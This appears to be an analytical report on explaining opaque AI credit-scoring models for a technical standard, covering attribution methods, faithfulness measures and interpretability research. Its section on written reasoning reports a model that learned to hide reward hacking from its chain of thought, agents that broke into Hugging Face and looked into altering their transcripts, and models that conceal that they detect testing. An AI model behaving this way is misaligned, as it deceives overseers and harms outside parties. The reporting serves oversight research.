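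Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps in two ways. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained models on images with shuffled labels, so that the models had no real pattern to learn, and compared their maps with those of models trained on the correct labels.

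Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. Their maps barely changed even when all the weights were random, so they could not have shown what the model had learned. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated Gradients had mixed results. Its maps still looked similar, but the signs of the attributions changed, so pixels that had counted for a label could now count against it. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that people should not judge these maps by appearance alone.

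Conclusions about particular methods are less settled. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that a method's result depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed some modified tests in which each image contained two objects but only one determined the label. Researchers still use the original check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image model, whose maps changed considerably when its weights were changed.

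The credit vendor could run a similar check by scrambling its model and generating a new explanation for the same application. If the explanation still listed "three changes of address" first, the lender would have good reason to distrust the explanation method. A different explanation would show that the method's output depended on the model, but the explanation could still be wrong.

### What attributions cannot reveal

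An applicant may not learn what they care about from an attribution, even a correct one. With the high-income, low-debt reference, the refused applicant's high debt is assigned −12.5 points. They might conclude that low debt would raise their score from 20 to 32.5, still too low for the loan. In fact it would raise the score to 40, and they would get the loan.

A different model could have the same attributions and make the applicant's conclusion correct, so the mistake does not come from a simple arithmetic error in the attribution.

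| Income | Debt | Original model | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 50 | 50 |
| High | High | 45 | 37.5 |
| Low | Low | 40 | 32.5 |
| Low | High | 20 | 20 |

With the same reference, both models give −17.5 for income and −12.5 for debt, so nobody could tell from the attributions which model the lender was using. But the applicant can get the loan under the original model by fixing either problem, while under the other they must fix both.

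Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a much more general version of this result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods that are both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference from the baseline. It is linear if it credits each input with its own effect when the model just adds separate effects together.

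Suppose someone uses such a method to tell whether a small rise in one input would raise or lower a model's output. The test's *sensitivity* is the share of rises in output that it correctly identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of falls that it correctly identifies. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the two cannot add up to more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves, with 0.5 for each.

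The proof works because a flexible model can behave one way near the applicant and very differently elsewhere. Attributions from complete and linear methods also depend on the model's behaviour elsewhere, so two models can behave in opposite ways near the applicant and still have the same attributions. Neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply. The proof does not directly cover decision trees, but both models in the table above could be decision trees.

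Bilodeau and colleagues also tested how often attributions mislead people in practice, which a theorem about the worst case can't show. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output depended much on the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the simpler datasets but failed on others, and nobody could have known in advance when they would work.

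A defender of SHAP could reply that this is a misuse of the method, which divides up the difference between an applicant's score and a baseline score and is not designed to predict the effect of a small change. That describes the mathematics correctly. But a refused applicant who reads that debt lowered their score by 12.5 points will naturally wonder what would happen if they paid it off, and the vendor should not present the attribution as an answer to that question.

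Running the model again with changed inputs is more reliable. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that a general search for hidden effects among ten inputs could take about 20,000 runs, even for a model whose output never changes abruptly. A specific question, such as whether repayments €200 a month lower would have been enough, takes one run.

Attributing a decision to groups of related inputs instead of single ones may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions if the inputs are correlated, but that attributions to groups can succeed. A lender might combine income, rent and repayments into one reason, "affordability", although the applicant would then learn less about what to change.

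### How to measure faithfulness

Most measures of faithfulness change the inputs and check whether the model responds as the explanation implies. They are more systematic versions of the behavioural-accuracy test on altered applications. Three common ones test different things:

- *Comprehensiveness* removes the inputs that the explanation picks out. The support for the decision should fall sharply.
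- *Sufficiency* keeps only those inputs. The support should hold up.
- *Infidelity* compares the changes that the attributions predict with the changes that actually occur. The gap should be small.

Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that the reason was high debt. If the vendor replaces the high debt with low debt, the score rises to 40 and the applicant is no longer refused, so the explanation does well on comprehensiveness. If the vendor keeps the high debt but replaces the low income with a high one, the score rises to 45. High debt alone was not enough for a refusal, so the explanation does badly on sufficiency.

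Shanklin and colleagues built an example in which a different explanation does best on each measure. Their model has four inputs and gives a score of 20. The three explanations, A, B and C, rank the inputs differently. The first two measures in the table use each explanation's top two inputs.

| Measure | Better result | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Higher | 14 | 15 | 19 |
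| Sufficiency | Lower | 19 | 13 | 14 |
| Infidelity | Lower | 0 | 25.5 | 28 |

A vendor could therefore report any of the three explanations as the most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight measures and argue that most of their differences arise because the measures test different claims, not because of measurement error. The general idea of faithfulness does not determine which claim an explanation makes. "High debt" could mean that the debt was necessary for the refusal, that it was enough for a refusal, or that it took off the most points. The lender has to decide which of these it is telling the applicant before anyone can choose the right test.

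A deletion test must replace each input it removes with another value, so its result also depends on the choice of reference. The replacement can create an applicant who could not exist, and the model may react unpredictably. A low score can then result from the unrealistic input rather than a bad explanation. Single-number scores have the same problem. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses one called the *faithfulness estimate*, which runs from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.8 means little unless the reader knows the replacement values.

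Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing explanation methods on models whose workings they know. If they build a model that ignores postcodes, any method that attributes any part of a decision to postcodes has failed. *XAI-Units* (2025) provides a collection of such tests, based on the small checks that programmers run on each part of a program. It points out that other measures mostly show how methods compare with each other, because nobody knows the correct attributions for an ordinary model.

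Researchers who test explanations against known answers have to choose those answers carefully. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods assigned importance to variables that had no statistical relationship with the outcome. But using such a variable can improve a model's predictions. Local living costs, for example, might not predict loan default on their own, yet help a model estimate how far an applicant's income goes. An explanation that mentions living costs would then be faithful to the model, though it would mislead anyone who took it to mean that people in expensive cities default more often.

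A method that passes every known-answer test can still fail on the vendor's model, which is much larger and may behave in ways the tests do not cover. Even so, the test results are better evidence than the method's popularity. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, people who chose between two conflicting explanations often justified their choice by citing the theory behind a method, its publication date or their own intuition about the case.

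### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks lenders should avoid most of these problems by not using opaque models for important decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that explaining such models is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could seriously harm society. She wants developers to build models from the start that people can understand.

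Her argument is strongest where an explanation has to be exact. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. A points table is already a complete description of the model, so the officer doesn't need LIME, a reference applicant or a faithfulness score. A vendor would also find it much harder to hide a penalty for women in a table that the auditor can read.

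Rudin also proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates this rule and predicts that it would keep black boxes out of nearly all high-stakes decisions. Nobody can test every interpretable model, so the proof would be impossible if the rule were taken literally. A more practical version would require the vendor to seriously try to build an interpretable model and publish how it compares with the black box.

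Several of the practitioners whom Habiba and colleagues interviewed had lost accuracy by switching to simpler models. Krishna and colleagues trained four kinds of model on the same data, so their experiments offer a small check on this. The simplest kind, logistic regression, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

| Model | Accuracy on defendants' risk scores | Accuracy on German loans |
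|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 74% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Boosted decision trees | 83% | 69% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simple model did about as well as the best opaque one on both datasets, but this is weak evidence for a modern lender. The loan test covered only 200 people, so one percentage point is two applicants. About 70% of the people in the full dataset were good customers, so a model that approved everyone would have been right about as often as the neural network. Krishna and colleagues were also studying explanations rather than trying to build the best credit model.

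A vendor with 410,000 past loans might gain more from a complex model, since that is enough data to detect subtler patterns. Even one percentage point of accuracy could matter, because it would mean 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000. When the lender has both kinds of model tested on past loans, the interpretable one should be carefully built, not a hastily made points table.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* indirectly gives Rudin some support. If different models can make the same predictions for different reasons, a lender may be able to choose one whose reasons it can understand and defend. This works only if at least one of the equally good models can be understood, which the lender cannot assume.

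Interpretable models also leave some problems unsolved. The four-score model is completely readable, but whether income or debt was the main reason for the refusal still depends on the reference. The officer can still see all four scores, though, and tell the applicant that fixing either problem would be enough. Readability also doesn't guarantee good oversight. In apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see a simple model's full workings were worse at catching its large mistakes.

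Rudin's approach works best when each input already means something to people, such as income or the number of missed payments. A single pixel or word fragment means little by itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes an image model whose design shows how much each patch of an image contributed to the result. Such a model could show that a forgery detector relied on the corner of a payslip, but not which details in that corner led it to classify the payslip as forged.

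The gap is wider for language, since nobody appears to have built a fully readable model that matches a large language model at understanding ordinary text. A lender that wants to process bank statements automatically could still limit the opaque language model to extracting figures, such as €900 for rent and €350 for debt repayments, and use a points table to turn them into a score. A loan officer could then check the figures against the statement and read the reasons for the score from the table.

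## Can interpretability research explain large language models well enough for a standard to rely on?

If a lender lets a language model produce the score itself, instead of only extracting figures for a points table, attribution methods no longer have the short list of inputs they rely on. The vendor's earlier credit model had 42 features, while a language model reading six months of bank statements might process 6,000 tokens.

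An attribution for the refused applicant might subtract 0.3 points for "12", 0.2 for "March" and 0.1 for "Ltd". A loan officer could not use these figures even if they were right. The important information in a bank statement is usually a pattern across many lines, such as a salary that arrives a little later every month. Deleting one of those lines may barely change the score, because the others still show the pattern.

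Attributions are even less helpful when the tool works as an agent. Suppose it opens the statements, looks up the applicant's employer, writes a summary and then scores it. An attribution for the last step might show that the words "unstable income" lowered the score. But the agent wrote those words itself, perhaps because the employer changed its name and the agent mistook this for a job loss. The officer needs to find the step where the mistake happened.

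An adopter would therefore rather know which intermediate conclusions the model reached and which of them changed the score. A lender would also want to know whether the model had inferred something it must not use, such as the applicant's ethnic origin from a surname. Interpretability research looks for such inferences inside the model, but it is far from complete. Anthropic, which publishes this research on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* website, opens the site by admitting that nobody really knows how modern language models work internally.

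### Neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which each layer updates. Part of each update comes from thousands of small units called *neurons*. A neuron takes the current list and calculates a single number, its activation *a*. It then adds *a* × *w* to the list, where *w* is a list of numbers that doesn't change with the text. Researchers can study which texts give a neuron a strong activation and what the neuron then adds.

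Early work mostly looked at the texts that activated a neuron, and often found no common theme. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the same paper, a rater scored the neurons of a small language model for how understandable they were, and the median score was 0 out of 14. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons has to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

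A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, simpler network that tries to separate the concepts again. Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point inside it. They then train the autoencoder on these recordings, without changing the language model. The autoencoder turns each recorded list x into a much longer list of *features* f, most of which are zero, and uses the features to build a copy x̂ of the original list. Training makes this total as small as possible:

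‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first part measures how much the copy differs from the original. The second part penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. With a high λ, each token activates only a few features, so the features are easier to name but the copy is less accurate.

Anthropic split 512 neurons in a model with only one layer into more than 4,000 features this way, and many had a clear theme, such as DNA sequences or legal language. To measure the error, the researchers replaced the real activations with the copy. The model lost about a fifth of what those neurons contributed to its predictions, and the features did not explain that missing part.

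A feature with a clear theme can also arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. According to the paper, sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. An assessor who sees a feature labelled "missed payments" would need to know how often the same procedure finds such features in an untrained network.

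### Tracing a circuit

In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a question to an answer, something a list of features does not show. The researchers trained *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. Replacing the neurons with transcoders let the researchers calculate how much each active feature strengthened or weakened later ones for a particular prompt. They drew the strongest links as a diagram, then tested it by changing features inside the original model.

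When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, so "because Dallas is in Texas" would be a rationale in the sense of ISO/IEC TS 6254.

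In a contrasting example, the model added 36 and 59 using one path that estimated the rough size of the answer and another that worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the units and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. That method correctly justifies the answer, but it is not the one the model used.

Anthropic reported that its diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Understanding one diagram took a few hours, even for prompts of a few dozen words. The lender's 6,000 tokens are far longer than that, and a method that works for a quarter of applicants would leave the rest without a reason.

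Each diagram also explains only one prompt, while the lender's auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. To find out, researchers would have to read the connections between features directly from the weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) explains why this is hard. Features share limited space inside a model, so two that never occur together in real text can still be strongly connected. An auditor might find a link from "nurse" to "default" and report discrimination, although the link never affected any applicant. The study used a transformer with a single layer, so this work is still far from explaining a commercial model.

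### Are single neurons readable after all?

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders explain an approximation of a model, and researchers have to train them for each model. They could avoid both problems if they could interpret the model's neurons directly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features do, and they developed a method for tracing circuits through neurons.

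In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. The best-known examples came from an old image model, InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to consist of arbitrary mixtures of features. Ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

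Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, only about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable. Many neurons that appear to detect a mixture of patterns developed one pattern from another. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

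Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The percentages depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. That is acceptable in an essay, but under a standard, two assessors who chose different thresholds would report different results for the same model.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides firmer measurements for another Qwen model. This model sends each token to a few groups of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those experts raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. A judge model given a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire, though the comparison was with random text. A lender cares about telling a passage about overdue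 rent from one about rent paid on time, which is presumably harder than telling it from a random passage.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by a group working with Anthropic, reaches a partly similar view by examining what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for two unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases because the tool is called John the Ripper. Judged by what it added to the output, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This figure measures something different from Cammarata's 90% and so does not confirm it, but both make interpreting neurons look less hopeless than it did in 2023.

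Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so people can still make sense of them, but a single neuron is unlikely to explain why a loan was refused.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on LessWrong, tested 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on added error. Larger models needed more neurons for each token, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest, but in the Granite family it rose only 1.4-fold. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one expert that is always switched on. If that expert is counted, their model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

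At 286,000 neurons per token, the applicant's 6,000 tokens would involve about 1.7 billion neuron activations. Most of these probably deal with grammar, dates and other routine matters, and circuit tracing might narrow them down. But even if Cammarata is right about every neuron, someone would still have to work out how the neurons combined to produce 540.

### The reasons a model writes down

Few businesses will see a diagram of features. The explanation they see most often is text that the model writes itself. Many recent models write out reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An officer who reads "the rent has gone up twice, so repayments would be tight" will naturally take this as the reason for the score.

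*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. When models learned in training to exploit hints that pointed to wrong answers, their chains of thought mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases in most test settings.

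A vendor could run the same test on its loan tool. It might add a line to 500 applications saying that a colleague expects the applicant to default, and find that this pushes 100 of them below the cut-off. If the tool's stated reasons mention the colleague in only 30 of those 100 cases, they omit something that affected the result in the other 70. The vendor would have to run each application through the tool several times, but it would not need access to the model's weights.

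The 2025 results are for old models, and newer ones may be harder to interpret. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings mean that a model can leave more out of its written reasoning and still get the answer, though neither measures how often models give false reasons.

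Some models can also control what they write there. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark did not yet exist. A standard that listed the tests available in one year could miss a weakness like this in the next.

Training can teach a model not to disclose what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass.

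In the passage of the report that Cheng quotes, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in its chain of thought. Anyone who read only the chain of thought would have thought the problem was going away. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

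This is a serious problem for any rule that rewards explanations that look good. Suppose an assessor reads 200 explanations of loan refusals and fails the vendor if any of them mentions the applicant's postcode. The easiest way to pass is to train the model until its explanations stop mentioning postcodes. Its scores may depend on postcodes as much as before, but the assessor has lost the clue that could have exposed this. The vendor can also cause this unintentionally. If it asks loan officers to rate explanations and trains the model on their ratings, the model may learn to leave out whatever the officers find objectionable.

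Ignoring the chain of thought would still be a mistake. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its system for monitoring chains of thought was not running, and would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, later relied mostly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning. The agents had looked into how to alter those transcripts, and METR found small alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated, but the transcripts were still the best evidence available. A lender can likewise use a model's chain of thought as a reason to examine a case more closely, without giving it to the applicant as the reason for a refusal.

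### What a standard would need

A committee could require a method only if different assessors would get the same result from it. Interpretability experiments do not always meet this condition, even on the same equipment. For the *Neuron Persona Library*, an anonymous project, researchers pushed each of the 442,368 neurons of Qwen3-8B up and down and asked the model "Who are you?" Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the only difference was the batch, the set of requests the computer processed together. The main findings were steadier. Of 580 clear cases in which the model claimed to be someone else, 536 came out the same in three different batch layouts. A standard could perhaps rely on a broad finding like this, but not on the exact wording of a reply.

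Sparse autoencoders add another source of variation, because two laboratories that train them with different settings will get different features. Neurons avoid this problem, since every assessor with the same model has the same neurons and can at least agree on which one they mean.

Error rates are a bigger obstacle. An assessor cannot compare the published figures because they measure different things, such as the share of a layer's contribution lost (a fifth), of prompts explained (a quarter) and of firings predicted (95%). None of them shows how often a method names a cause that did not affect the score, which is the error rate that matters most for the loan. Meloux and colleagues want researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, with stated uncertainty and tests against specific alternatives. If researchers did this, a standard could set limits for their results. They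 might report, for example, that "unstable income" lowered the score by 40 points, give or take 15, and that they found no such effect when they ran the same analysis on a scrambled model.

Some researchers have begun to test their methods on models with known faults. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons help an auditor discover behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. These tests resemble the known-answer tests for attribution methods and have the same weakness, since a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

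Some methods take much more work than others. Reading neurons requires no extra training, while a sparse autoencoder has to be trained again for each new model, and tracing a circuit by hand takes an expert hours. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a 2025 review of AI safety research, estimates that only the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on understanding models in this way. They could not examine every vendor's product, even if they stopped doing research. AI agents may change this, since they already write neuron descriptions at Goodfire, but assessors would then need error rates for the agents as well.

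Current methods are furthest from meeting the requirement that someone other than the maker be able to use them. All of them except tests of the written reasons need a model's weights or activations. The vendor in the loan case reaches the model through an API and has neither. METR had unusual access to OpenAI and still could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident.

Outsiders can study open models freely. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026), for example, describes replacing the components of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with transcoders. But it is unclear how far such results apply to other models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's work and expects at least some of it to transfer, but regrets that nobody outside the large laboratories can check whether it applies to their unpublished architectures.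 If a standard required these methods now, most vendors would have to ask the model's maker to apply them and accept the results without being able to check them.

Interpretability researchers themselves treat many basic questions as open, and a large group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere titled its survey of the field *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). A committee could describe interpretability methods in a Technical Specification, but it would be premature to write a requirement (a "shall") that depends on them.

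### The optimists' case

Optimists can reply that a method can be useful without explaining everything, and the two best-known interpretability teams now work on that basis. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. They wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours" (quoted by Henry), including those of agents. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic. Its team used to aim mainly to understand models completely, and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not mention.

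Both announcements also support the sceptics, since they postpone the full explanation a lender might have hoped for. But narrower methods already inform decisions about releasing models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often detected when it was being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with being tested and checked how the model behaved without them.

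When auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic used a method that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed their findings with independent methods.

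These descriptions can also reveal traits that a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. A lender would want to know whether the model had guessed an applicant's gender from a bank statement. However, the training rewards only accurate reconstruction of the activation and doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions. A model may also infer an applicant's gender without letting it affect the score. Testing whether gender affected the score would require changing it, either in the application or inside the model, and seeing whether the score changed.

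The audits show that one developer, Anthropic, finds these methods worth using, but not that a bad result would have stopped a release. Anthropic used the methods alongside many other kinds of evidence, and there was no required passing mark for them.

Detectors, which look for one specific thing inside a model, may be the most promising candidates for a standard. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking. The company built *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to detect the signal in real time. Shone and Dunlap found that single neurons can also serve as detectors. These neurons usually recognise harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

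Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. If Goodfire, the leading independent supplier of such tools, joined a model maker, outside assessors would have one fewer independent supplier to use.

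Even so, detectors suit a standard better than explanations do, because testers can measure their error rates. Suppose the maker tests a probe for the use of ethnic origin on 1,000 applications, and already knows that changing the applicant's apparent origin changes the score in 50 of them. The probe flags 40 of those 50, and 19 of the other 950. It misses 20% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 2% of the rest, and about a third of its flags are wrong. A committee could set limits for these rates, and another laboratory with access to the model could check them. The auditor could then use the flags to decide which files to open first, but they would not give the applicant a reason for the decision.

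## What can a standard realistically require of an opaque system?

A committee can usefully require only what an assessor can check, but an assessor can check a good deal about an opaque system without understanding how it works. Possible requirements fall into six kinds: disclosure, record-keeping, tests of the system's behaviour, tests of its explanations, limits on the type of model, and duties for the people who use the system.

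The table gives one draft clause of each kind for the lender's original credit model, followed by a clause that nobody can check. The numbers are illustrative. Annex A would list groups of customers, and Annex B would give a reference value for each input.

| Kind | Draft clause | Evidence for the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Before the lender uses a new version, the vendor shall state what share of past borrowers scoring 580 or more defaulted within 24 months, for each group in Annex A. | The dated document, and the test data for recalculating the figures |
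| Record-keeping | For each score, the system shall record the data the model received, its version, the result and the time. The lender shall keep the record for 36 months. | Records of 50 refusals that the assessor picks, which give the same scores when run again |
| Behaviour | Raising an applicant's income by 10%, with no other change, shall not lower the score in any of 2,000 past applications. | The assessor's own runs |
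| Explanations | The first reason in a refusal notice shall be the input that raises the score most when changed alone to its value in Annex B. This shall hold for at least 95% of 300 refusals. | The notices, and runs with each input changed in turn |
| Type of model | The score shall be the sum of points from a table of at most 15 inputs, which the vendor shall give to the lender. | The table, and 100 scores that the assessor works out by hand |
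| Duties on users | Each year the lender shall add 200 past applications with known data errors to its officers' ordinary work. The officers shall catch at least 70% of the errors. | The altered files and the officers' decisions |
| Not checkable | The system shall be explainable. | None that two assessors would have to agree on |

### What would remain unknown

Under the disclosure clause, the lender would learn how often accepted borrowers in each group default, but not why one group defaults more often or whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid. An auditor could use the records to replay any refusal, but would get the same 540 with no reason for it. The lender would also have to store rejected applicants' financial data for three years.

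A model can pass the behaviour test and still fail for some applicants, but the assessor can calculate how large that share could plausibly be. If the model fails for a share p of applicants, the chance of finding no failures in 2,000 random applications is (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.15%, so the true rate is probably lower than that. But at a lender with 100,000 applicants a year, a rate of 0.15% would mean 150 people whose scores would fall if they earned more. The test also covers only one kind of change, and its result applies only to applicants like those in the sample.

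To check 300 notices from a model with 42 inputs, the assessor needs 12,600 altered runs, which is a small job for a computer. A vendor could legitimately pass by using the same experiment to write its notices, because the clause defines the first reason as the single change that would have helped most, and the experiment finds that change. The applicant still wouldn't learn whether two changes together would have helped more. Different values in Annex B could also put a different reason first.

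For the tool based on a language model, the assessor could change whole items in the bank statement, such as the rent or salary, and average the scores from several runs.

If the clause on the type of model applies, the assessor can see exactly how the points produce the score. This does not settle whether 25 points is a fair penalty for a missed payment. The data may also be wrong. If a language model reads the bank statement and mistakes a rent of €900 for €9,000, some of the points will be wrong even though the total is added up correctly.

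The test of loan officers shows whether they notice the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. Officers who know about the test may also be more alert than usual.

### Why "shall be explainable" fails

The last clause in the table doesn't specify who has to understand what. Without misapplying it, one assessor might pass a vendor whose engineers can read a SHAP chart for every score, while another might fail the same vendor because applicants can't read the charts. Definitions and requirements for transparency also tend to be vague in the documents that Genovesi and colleagues compared.

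"Explainability" has conflicting definitions. In *Managing explanations*, a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how. They note that NIST uses the two words the other way round. They point out that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to answer "yes, to a certain extent", which doesn't help an assessor who must write "pass" or "fail".

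A standards committee could make the clause testable by specifying who must understand the explanation and what they must be able to do with it. For example, the clause could require that at least 16 of 20 refused applicants, after reading their notices, can name a change that would have raised their score, and that rerunning the model with that change confirms it. This tests both whether people understand the explanation and whether it is true.

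### Do assessors reach the same result?

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored 30 security controls on a scale from 0 to 3. They agreed on 18 and differed by one level on 11 of the other 12. The paper finds the scoring stable enough for its purpose, since small differences have little effect on its later calculations. Such differences matter more for a certificate, because a single level can decide whether a product reaches the pass mark.

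The assessors disagreed most where the evidence was a written description with nothing specific to inspect. The test was small and concerned security rather than explanations, but the result is a good reason to ask for logs, data and test runs instead of a policy document.

Automating the scoring would not remove the disagreement. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposed method for adding detail to ISO/IEC 42001 assessments, applies fixed rules to evidence that an assessor has coded. The same coding always gives the same result, but the paper acknowledges that independent assessors may not agree.

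Tests of behaviour also need an agreed way of calculating the result. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, compared its experiments with UK guidance, which recommends checking identical and similar prompts, and with the AI Act, which requires consistency. The provisions it cites do not prescribe a common statistic for how well repeated runs agree. Suppose the language-model tool assesses one applicant ten times and approves the loan nine times. The vendor could truthfully report that 90% of the runs gave the most common answer, that 80% of all pairs of runs agreed, or that the tool was inconsistent for this applicant.

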